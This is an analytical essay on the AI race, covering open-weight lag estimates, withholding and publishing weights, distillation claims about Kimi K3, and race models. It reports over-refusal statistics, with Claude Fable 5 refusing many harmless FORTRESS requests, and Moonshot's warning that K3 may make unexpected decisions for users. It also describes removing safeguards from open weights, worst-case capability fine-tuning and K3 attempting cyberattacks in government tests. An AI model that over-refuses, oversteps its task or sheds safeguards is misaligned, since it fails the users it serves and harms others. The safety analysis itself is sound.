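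The choice of tests accounts for much of the variation. V4 Pro was about as good as models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, but only about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's benchmarks. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide, because developers can't tune their models to its unpublished tests.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is another example. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index that gives a lot of weight to everyday programming and agent tasks. The model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch index.

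A model's measured lag also depends on the date, because the lag grows every day until a successor appears. Raschka calculates that Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

It is unclear whether followers are catching up faster. AISI's latest figure is shorter than the lag of 6 to 10 months it found in cyber skills through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general lag grew slightly over a similar period. Cloutier and colleagues look at how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each new stage of AI development. The lag was eight and a half months for reasoning models but only about five for Claude Opus 4.5, which made AI agents much more reliable.

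These results are compatible if the lag grows and shrinks in cycles. A leader makes a discovery and pulls ahead, then loses its advantage as others work out the method. In the summer of 2024, for example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index. The gap reopened that September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

### Why release dates understate the lag

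All these measurements count from the day a model became available, which can be long after its developer finished it. The follower may also wait before releasing its own model. The lag between the dates on which the two companies had comparable models is therefore

true lag = lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait.

Suppose a leader finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 May. A follower finishes an equally good one on 1 August and releases it on 1 September. The release dates are four months apart, but the leader had the capability seven months earlier, because it waited four months to release its model and the follower waited only one.

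Developers do sometimes wait this long before releasing or announcing a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Safety testing takes up part of this time, and scaling01 believes that American companies do more of it than Chinese ones, which might add a month to the true lag. But the GPT-4 case shows that long waits aren't new, so they can't easily explain why followers seem to have caught up faster in recent years.

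Epoch AI's index doesn't include models that the leader never releases, so a follower may appear to have caught up with the frontier when it has only matched the best public model. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, scaling01 suspected that this was happening and argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166 on the index, about ten points above Kimi K3's provisional score. This shows how quickly an apparent tie can disappear, though it doesn't prove that Claude Fable 5.1 was ready in July.

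### The most that withholding can delay a follower

Withholding a model delays a follower only up to the point where working alone is as quick as waiting for access. Suppose a follower needs seven months to match a new model from its announcement alone, but four months with access to it. If the developer announces the model but withholds it, the follower can start on its own or wait for access. It will finish by the quicker route, so withholding the model delays it by at most three months.

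| Months withheld | Finish by waiting for access | Finish by working alone | Actual finish | Delay caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 4 | Month 7 | Month 4 | None |
| 2 | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| 3 | Month 7 | Month 7 | Month 7 | 3 months |
| 6 | Month 10 | Month 7 | Month 7 | 3 months |
| 12 | Month 16 | Month 7 | Month 7 | 3 months |

Withholding for two months delays the follower by two months, but withholding for six delays it by only three. In general, if W is the time withheld, A the time the follower needs from the announcement alone, and B the time it needs with access, then

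delay = the smaller of W and (A − B).

Withholding the model can delay the follower by at most A − B, the difference between the follower's two times. Keeping it private beyond that point does not further delay this follower in reaching that level of capability.

The table assumes that work done before the release is useless once access arrives. In practice, some of it would carry over, so the delay would be shorter. If the follower completes two sevenths of the job in the first two months, the remaining five sevenths take 2.9 months with access. The follower finishes after 4.9 months, so withholding the model for two months delays it by less than one month. The maximum delay is still three months, but the developer would have to withhold the model for all seven months to cause it.

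The rule also assumes that the developer announces the model. If it tells nobody for two months and nothing leaks, the follower starts two months later, on top of any delay from withholding. A developer that announces a model but keeps it private has already shown its rivals that the method works.

Researchers have measured only part of what the rule requires. The lags of open-weight models give a rough estimate of B, because their developers could use the leaders' public models while they worked. But a lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, whereas B is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ a lot. When Kimi K3 was about five months behind, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would need eight and a half months from April to match Mythos Preview.

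No one has systematically measured A. AlphaFold 2 suggests about seven months, but that case comes from another field and the copy was not as good. A second case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model with similarly strong hacking skills had arrived about five months after the announcement. That is no longer than AISI's lag for models that anyone could buy, so withholding may have caused little delay in this case. But Anthropic had released the closely related Claude Fable 5 in June, so five months is not a clean measurement of A.

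Nobody has measured A − B directly. To do so, researchers would need to compare similar followers working towards the same capability, some with access to the leader's model and some without.

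## What publishing the weights adds

A follower that pays for hosted access gets only a model's outputs. If the developer publishes the weights, other laboratories can start from the finished model, study how it works and keep it for good. The most closely watched case of 2026 is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July.

### What other developers can do with the weights

Pretraining is the costliest step for most developers, and open weights let them skip it. Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its open-weight model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. Suppose another developer adapts Inkling with 20 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation in both kinds of training, and

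45 trillion ÷ 20 billion = 2,250,

so the adaptation needs about 1/2,250 of the compute, before any reinforcement learning. Small changes can be very quick. When Thinking Machines asked Inkling to retrain itself to write without the letter "e", the model wrote the training job, ran it and tested the result in about 27 minutes. Some hosted services also offer fine-tuning, but the host decides what changes to allow and keeps the modified model.

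Open weights also let a developer generate as much training data as its hardware can produce, without account checks or usage limits. The developer also sees the model's full reasoning and the probability of every token. Anthropic's defences against distillation have no equivalent for open weights.

Researchers can also inspect the model's design. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) examines a part of K3 that selects which earlier layers each layer draws on. It counts 187 places in the published file that store the numbers for this selection, and finds that one has no effect because the first layer has only one source to select from. A paper can describe such a mechanism, but outsiders need the weights to see how a full-sized model learned to use it.

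Finally, a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model even if its developer withdraws it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

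### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 and began selling access to it on 16 July 2026. On 27 July it published the weights, a technical report and three tools from its training system, as Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The download is 1.56 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price. The extra capacity was useful because Moonshot had paused new subscriptions when demand exceeded its computing power.

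K3 is a mixture of experts, a network with many parallel sections of which only a few work at a time. For each token, it chooses 16 of 896 sections and uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. In 69 of its 93 layers, it also replaces standard attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each new token with every earlier one. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), credits these and other changes with making training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous generation, Kimi K2.

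The announcement acknowledges that K3 is weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives some scores from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, which came out with the weights. The first row is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, as reported in *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
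|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Nine tests combined | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| SWE-Marathon | Long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Very hard expert questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
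| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work (a rating, not a percentage) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

K3 won on SWE-Marathon, but Fable's safeguards triggered its fallback to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered Fable's score. K3 does best on tests where all three models score similarly, such as GPQA, and falls further behind on the physics problems.

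Early reactions varied. In blind comparisons on the testing site Arena, developers preferred K3 for building web pages, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert more cautiously estimated that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with six as his median guess. He expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot had run every test at the model's maximum effort. He also cited a preliminary score on the Epoch index that placed K3 about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

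The two estimates overlap, and which is better depends on the kind of work. Mowshowitz's fits harder tasks better. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government testers, tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The most capable American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. But it got further than the previous best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which reached step 11.

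### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation but also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

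The dates limit how much Fable can have contributed. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Fortune (2026) also reported on the temporary export controls, which kept Fable off the market from 12 June to 1 July, or 19 of those days. Moonshot therefore had about

37 − 19 = 18 days

in which to collect Fable's answers and train on them before the announcement.

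Eighteen days is too short for pretraining, and K3's training data reportedly end in early 2026. But it is enough time for some fine-tuning, or for using Fable to grade K3's attempts during reinforcement learning. Chinese companies can move quickly when a new model appears, as MiniMax has shown.

Older Claude models were available for much longer, so the same limit doesn't apply to them. By Lambert's conversion, the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July total 230 billion to 575 billion tokens. Some of those exchanges were requests from Moonshot's own customers, and some may have come after K3 was finished, so the amount that went into K3 must be smaller. It could still exceed Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set.

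K3's behaviour also suggests that Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs. Mowshowitz collected reports from users, one of whom found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. That alone is weak evidence, because the web now contains a lot of text by and about Claude. Another user noticed that K3's reasoning resembles Claude's, down to a habit of ending with decisions about formatting. This resemblance is stronger evidence because Anthropic hides most of Claude's reasoning, so K3 is less likely to have picked up the habit from public web pages.

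The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites the weak cyber results as further evidence of distillation. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of hacking. The results are consistent with distillation, but there are simpler explanations. Moonshot may have left hacking out of its training data, and open-weight models have generally been weakest on long, difficult tasks.

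Distillation probably played a part, though more likely through several Claude models than through Fable alone. Lambert believes it contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" and gives more credit to Moonshot's engineering. The researcher Gavin Leech, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that distillation accounts for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains, and tuning for benchmarks for much more. Nobody outside Moonshot can check these estimates. But K3's size explains many of its gains, and a company can't get a pretrained model of 2.8 trillion parameters by collecting another model's answers for a few weeks.

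### How leaders and third parties use published models

Thinking Machines used a Chinese model's outputs to train Inkling, which it released the day before Moonshot announced K3. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final training phase used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Raschka adds that this data was used for the first round of fine-tuning and that most of the later compute went into reinforcement learning. Because K2.5's weights were public, Thinking Machines did not need fraudulent accounts to get its outputs. Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling itself, but the design of the expert layers "largely follows" DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese open-weight model.

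Inkling later scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of programming in a command-line environment, compared with 51.3% for K2.5. The two were almost equal on Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 was well ahead on both benchmarks, and Thinking Machines says that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed. Published models helped a new company reach a respectable level with its first release, though still below the frontier.

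Laboratories with more compute than Moonshot can use its methods too. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with Attention Residuals, the mechanism for choosing between layers, needed 20% less training compute to match an ordinary one. If the saving holds at larger sizes, a large laboratory's compute budget goes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as far. Moonshot also published the code that makes its new attention method run fast, and the system of isolated virtual computers in which K3 practised tasks. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* counts 51 million of these virtual computers during training.

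OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their models, so it is unclear whether either has gained much from this. Leech suspects that the leading American companies already had equivalents of most of K3's techniques. Academics have benefited. *Complex KDA* (2026), for example, analyses Kimi Delta Attention and tries to make it more expressive. The work used publicly funded European supercomputers.

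But most of this exchange doesn't depend on weights. Lambert traces Kimi Delta Attention back to Gated Delta Networks, which researchers introduced in late 2024, building on an earlier design called Mamba. Related designs then appeared in Olmo, Alibaba's Qwen models and Nvidia's Nemotron models. Laboratories could learn the idea from papers and code. If Moonshot had published its technical report but kept K3's weights private, rivals could still have adopted the architecture, though they would have had no large working example to examine.

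### What alignment is worth once the weights are public

A user with enough skill and motive can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The developer can't see this happen or close the user's account, so refusal training offers little protection against such users.

Alignment still affects most use, because most people use models without modifying them. Few of them could run K3 themselves, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips. They use Moonshot's app or another company's hosted version, where the host can keep the original behaviour and add filters. A business that adapts a model for customer service has no reason to remove its refusals, and would be embarrassed if they disappeared.

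Alignment also involves more than refusals. A model that follows instructions, admits uncertainty and stays within its task is more useful to nearly everyone, including people with bad intentions, so users have little reason to train these qualities away. Faults persist too. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. Anyone who installs K3 gets that tendency and has to correct it with explicit instructions or more training.

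Developers' choices about defaults therefore matter even for open weights, and these choices vary widely. Thinking Machines compared models on FORTRESS, a benchmark of harmful requests about subjects such as weapons and violence, and harmless requests that resemble them. A higher score on the harmful requests means the model refused more of them.

| Model | Weights | Score on harmful requests | Score on harmless requests |
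|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Inkling did much better on harmful requests than Kimi K2.5, one of the models that supplied its training data. So a developer that does its own safety training can use training data from a more permissive model and still produce a more cautious one. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, so an attacker would have had little to remove in that area.

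Since safeguards may not survive, a developer considering publishing a model needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI tried to find out before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. The two gpt-oss models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI's researchers imitated a well-equipped attacker by training gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other models.

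Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it measures what the model can do after an attacker has made it as dangerous as they can. It has two weaknesses. OpenAI could use only the training methods and tools of 2025, but the weights will still be available when better methods and tools exist. The test also compares the model with existing open models, so a release looks safe if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, even though ten such releases could add up to a large increase.

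Developers who underestimate a model's danger can't undo the mistake after publishing its weights. AISI, quoted in The Decoder, describes the growing cyber skills of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Mowshowitz put the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10%, and the chance that it was a serious mistake at about 2%. Lambert was less worried and thought that even Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos would do relatively minor harm as an open-weight model. But he still wanted the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appeared.

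### A faster frontier or a shorter lag?

Supporters of openness argue that it speeds up the whole field because every laboratory can build on the others' work instead of repeating it, and thousands of outside researchers can find improvements the original developer missed. Mowshowitz calls this a straightforward case and thinks the effect was important in the past. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* makes a similar point about Moonshot, whose shortage of compute pushed it towards more efficient designs that all developers can now use.

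The opposing view is that open weights mostly help developers who are behind. A leader already has a better model, so it gains nothing from building on a weaker one or training on its answers. It might pick up a useful technique, but a follower gets the technique, the base model and the training data. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, goes further and calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that cheap competition discourages investment in the next frontier model.

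The evidence so far suggests that publishing weights does more to shorten the lag behind the best models than to speed up progress at the frontier. Thinking Machines got training data and a proven design from open models, but its first model was still well behind the leaders. K3 was stronger than earlier open models, though no stronger than what Anthropic and OpenAI were already selling. The best evidence for faster progress at the frontier is that new attention methods spread from universities to very large models in under two years, but they spread mainly through papers and code rather than published weights.

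This evidence comes mostly from followers, and a leader can learn the least from their models. The closest to an exception is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which briefly matched the best closed model. OpenAI soon moved ahead again with a reasoning model, but that model relied on research OpenAI had begun before Llama 3.1 came out.

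## How a release changes what rivals decide to do

A laboratory can learn from a rival's newly released model, but it may also respond by spending more on research, launching its own model sooner, cutting its testing short, or no longer trying to compete. These responses have very different effects on the pace of progress and on safety, though people often call the first three "racing".

### The rival's decision

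Suppose a follower is considering an all-out effort to catch up with a leader. Success would be worth 100, and the effort costs 20 whether or not it succeeds. The chance of success is 0.4 if the leader is 3 months ahead and 0.1 if the leader is 12 months ahead. The effort is therefore worth

0.4 × 100 − 20 = +20 if the gap is 3 months

0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 if the gap is 12 months.

If the leader keeps its model private, the follower may not know whether the gap is 3 months or 12. If it thinks both are equally likely, its chance of success is 0.25 and the expected value of the effort is +5, so it goes ahead. It would stop if a release revealed a 12-month gap. A release that revealed a 3-month gap would make success look more likely but wouldn't change the follower's decision.

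Good news matters more to a more pessimistic follower. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that the gap is small, its chance of success is 0.16 and the effort is worth −4, so it stays out of the race unless a release shows that the leader is close. The break-even point is a one-in-three chance that the gap is small, so the effect of a release depends on what rivals believed beforehand.

A release can also change the follower's odds of catching up. If the follower can distil the leader's model, its chance of closing a 12-month gap might rise from 0.1 to 0.25, and the effort would be worth +5 again. The decision also depends on what the follower would lose by failing. If it would also lose an existing business worth 150, success would be worth 250 more than failure, and trying would be worth 0.1 × 250 − 20 = +5 even with a 0.1 chance of success. A large company with a business to protect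 may therefore try to catch up with a leader when a start-up would not.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses a similar decision. A leading laboratory can warn the public about a dangerous capability, but the warning also suggests that the laboratory has made progress. In Ding's numerical example, a rival that accelerates gains 4 if the leader has reached an important milestone and loses 6 if it has not. Before any news, the rival expects to lose 1.4 by accelerating. Verified evidence of the danger raises the chance that the leader has reached the milestone to 70%, and the expected result becomes

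0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = +1.

A warning meant to protect people can therefore prompt a rival to try to catch up. Ding assumes the rival still has a realistic chance of doing so, and notes that the effect reverses if the lead is insurmountable.

The most advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so in Ding's model they issue fewer warnings. In one version of the example, letting them report dangers confidentially as well as publicly cuts the chance that a public warning triggers a chase from about 61% to 8%.

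### Why a close race may be less safe

Competition can also affect how much safety a laboratory is willing to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

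The teams also have a level of "enmity", e, which measures how much they mind losing. At e = 0, a team does not care who succeeds, while at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its capability advantage over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

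(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its advantage over the second team and e is the level of enmity between them. With full enmity (e = 1), an advantage of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If a release helps the second team narrow the gap to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

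Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can increase the danger. The table applies their formulas to two teams, whose capabilities are random numbers between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters relative to risk-taking.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster: maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster: maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
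|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. This makes public information more dangerous in the first example, but public information is safer in the second, where enmity is lower and capability matters less.

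A release moves laboratories towards the bottom row, because rivals can test the new AI model and compare it with their own. But the race model treats AI development as a single race with one finish. Real companies release AI models every few months and can lose one round without losing everything, so they have less reason to take risks than the teams in the race model do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the concern about followers, as its title indicates. It also calculates when safe development can last. In its game, two developers who always act safely earn 59 each. If one of them switches to unsafe development, it earns 121.6 unless there is a disaster. Staying safe is therefore the better choice only if the chance of disaster is at least

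1 − 59 / 121.6 = 51.5%.

Even above that level, if two developers are both unsafe, neither has a reason to change on its own until the chance of disaster reaches about 92%.

### Openness and the size of the gap

Publishing code, research or weights shows rivals how far behind they are and also helps them catch up. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expects openness to make the race closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can get near the frontier.

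Bostrom worries most that a leader in a close race cannot pause. Suppose a safety measure takes six months to build and test after the rest of an AI system is ready. A laboratory a year ahead could do this work and keep its lead, but one two months ahead could not. A safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable creates the same problem. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

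Bostrom is less certain about the effect on speed. A rule that forced every developer to publish would reduce the profit from new ideas, but companies would still have some reasons to do research. It would give them the expertise to use other people's discoveries, a short head start with their own, and a way to attract researchers who want to publish. If a single developer chose to be more open, the rules of the market would stay the same and others could build on its work, which Bostrom thinks would probably speed up progress, but only modestly.

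*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its findings at once and all of them share one frontier. With three laboratories, each then has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize however much research it does, so none can gain on the others by working faster. Research falls to the level the laboratories would have chosen if they had decided together. This result depends on every laboratory taking part. A laboratory that published alone would help its rivals while they were still competing with one another.

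Some laboratories publish even when their rivals don't, and Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, explain why this can be rational. They assume that a laboratory cares about its own progress minus that of its best rival. Opening a model brings improvements from outside developers and makes recruiting easier, but it also helps rivals. A laboratory therefore opens its model if it gains more than its best rival does.

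Suppose three laboratories stand at 100, 90 and 70 points. If the last one opens its model, it gains 5 points, the leader gains 1 and the second laboratory gains 8. The last laboratory moves from 30 points behind the leader to 26 behind, so it benefits from opening the model. If the leader opened its model instead, it might gain 5 points while the second laboratory gained 12. Its lead would shrink from 10 points to 3, so it keeps the model closed.

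Followers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek currently publish their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) is consistent with this pattern, finding that a larger quality lead over open models favours staying closed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds commercial motives for releasing a model, such as lowering the price of a competitor's product or setting a technical standard.

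When the last laboratory in the example opens its model, the leader moves to 101 and the second laboratory to 98, so the gap between them falls from 10 points to 3. The last laboratory has no reason to consider this side effect. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader would respond by cutting safety. Mladenovic and colleagues treat each laboratory's own research as fixed, so they can explain who publishes but not whether rivals then work harder.

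### Do free models make racing less profitable?

Dean Ball and some participants in online discussions of AI safety argue that open models weaken the race by making winning less profitable. For example, suppose a company sells a closed model that each customer values at $30 a month, and is considering a successor worth $40. Suppose also that customers will pay only for the improvement over the best free model.

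| Value of the best free model | Price of the current model | Price of the successor | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| $20 | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| $35 | $0 | $5 | $5 |

When the free model's value rises from $10 to $20, the company's revenue falls, but upgrading its own model still earns it an extra $10 per customer. The incentive to upgrade shrinks only when the free model becomes better than the company's current one. On these assumptions, better open models either weaken the incentive to race or leave it unchanged.

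Critics reply that companies consider more than the extra profit from an upgrade. A company that needs $5 per customer to survive could keep selling its current model in the first two cases, but in the third it has to upgrade or close. Companies also release models sooner to gain prestige and future market share. A company known for the best open model may release its next one sooner when a competitor publishes something better, even if neither company earns much from its model. Founders also tend to be confident of success, so falling profits may take a long time to discourage them.

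Governments may care even less about profit. An open model can bring a country's researchers close enough to the frontier that their government decides it could win a race it had considered lost. The profit argument is therefore strongest for companies that must justify each new model by its expected return.

### Faster research or an earlier launch?

A company can respond to a rival without speeding up its research. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies that each want to launch first, although their products improve with time. Suppose the market is worth 100 if the products launch in month 12, and 80 if they launch less finished in month 9. The first company to launch gets 70% of the market, and companies that launch together split it equally.

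| | Rival launches in month 9 | Rival launches in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Company launches in month 9 | 40 | 56 |
| Company launches in month 12 | 30 | 50 |

Each company does better by launching in month 9, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch early and earn 40 each, although they would each have earned 50 if both had waited. The public gets the models three months sooner, but research has not advanced any faster.

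A company can save the three months in pretraining, post-training, safety testing or product design. The training stages largely determine how capable a model is, so a company trying to beat a rival will be reluctant to shorten them and is more likely to shorten testing and product design. Speeding up research would require more chips, more people or better methods, which usually take longer to arrange.

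In Qi's model, companies launch too early because they ignore some of the harm that an unfinished AI model does to others. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds instead that a planner acting for society would release models more often than competing companies do, six times a year against four in one comparison, because customers get more value from new models than companies can charge for. The results differ because the two analyses emphasise different effects. Frequent releases look good if they mainly benefit customers, and worse if each one leaves less time to make a dangerous model safe.

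In Qi's model, companies can agree to wait if their commitments are public and others can detect a breach. A compulsory waiting period can backfire if developers have to stop work on a model when they announce it, because this gives them a reason to announce earlier, with a less finished model.

### Claude, ChatGPT and Google

The first Claude is the best-known case of a laboratory holding back a model to avoid a race. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 article for TIME, reports that Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished training the model in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, knew that a release could make the company rich and famous but worried about the consequences. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023.

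Amodei gave a fuller explanation in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic feared a release would "kick off an arms race", and that waiting was "very commercially expensive". NDTV reports that he also feared other companies would feel pressure to launch models without proper safety checks.

The effect of Anthropic's well-documented decision to keep Claude private is unclear. At most, it postponed the race to build chatbots by a few months, from the summer to the launch of ChatGPT at the end of November. It may not have done even that, because a chatbot from a little-known start-up might not have become as popular as ChatGPT or alarmed Google as much. Some online commentators have speculated that people at OpenAI heard about Claude and hurried to launch ChatGPT. If they are right, keeping Claude private did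 not remove the pressure on rivals.

Anthropic later became less willing to hold back alone. Qi reports that in February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models when safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

Google's response to ChatGPT is much better documented. The company had been cautious about letting people use its AI systems, but within a month of ChatGPT's launch, its management had declared a "code red". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams to AI products, and the company planned 20 new ones for 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). Fortune (2023) also reported that Google had told one AI team in an internal memo to prioritise a response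 to ChatGPT.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, just over two months after ChatGPT appeared. Fortune noted that Bard used LaMDA, a language model Google already had. Google's first response was therefore mainly to launch existing technology sooner.

Some evidence also suggests that Google relaxed its safety standards. WIRED interviewed more than 50 current and former employees for *Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI* (2025), whose subtitle lists "lowering some guardrails" among the company's responses. According to Quartz's summary of the interviews, Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor. Sissie Hsiao, who led the project, said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

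Google's research changed more slowly. Its leading AI researchers began working together on the model that became Gemini, which probably helped Google advance faster. The company also tightened its control over what they published, which made it harder for others to learn from its work.

The case fits the earlier example of a company with a business to protect. Google's technology was not far behind OpenAI's, and ChatGPT threatened its search engine. Google also faced pressure from Microsoft, its rival in search, which was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI and adding OpenAI's technology to its own products. Google might have responded less strongly to the same chatbot from a company without such a partner.

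### Claude 3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's "code red"

Some people concerned with AI safety thought Anthropic made a mistake by releasing Claude 3 in March 2024. They had understood that Anthropic would avoid pushing the frontier forward. According to a participant in the dispute, Anthropic denied having such a policy and said it believed Claude 3 was noticeably better than any other available model.

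Critics of Claude 3's release feared that OpenAI would try to retake the lead by releasing its next model sooner, with less testing, or by moving chips and staff away from safety research. Defenders answered that Claude 3 was only slightly ahead, and that OpenAI already faced pressure from Google's Gemini Ultra. Some also argued that Anthropic could set safety trends only if it stayed near the frontier.

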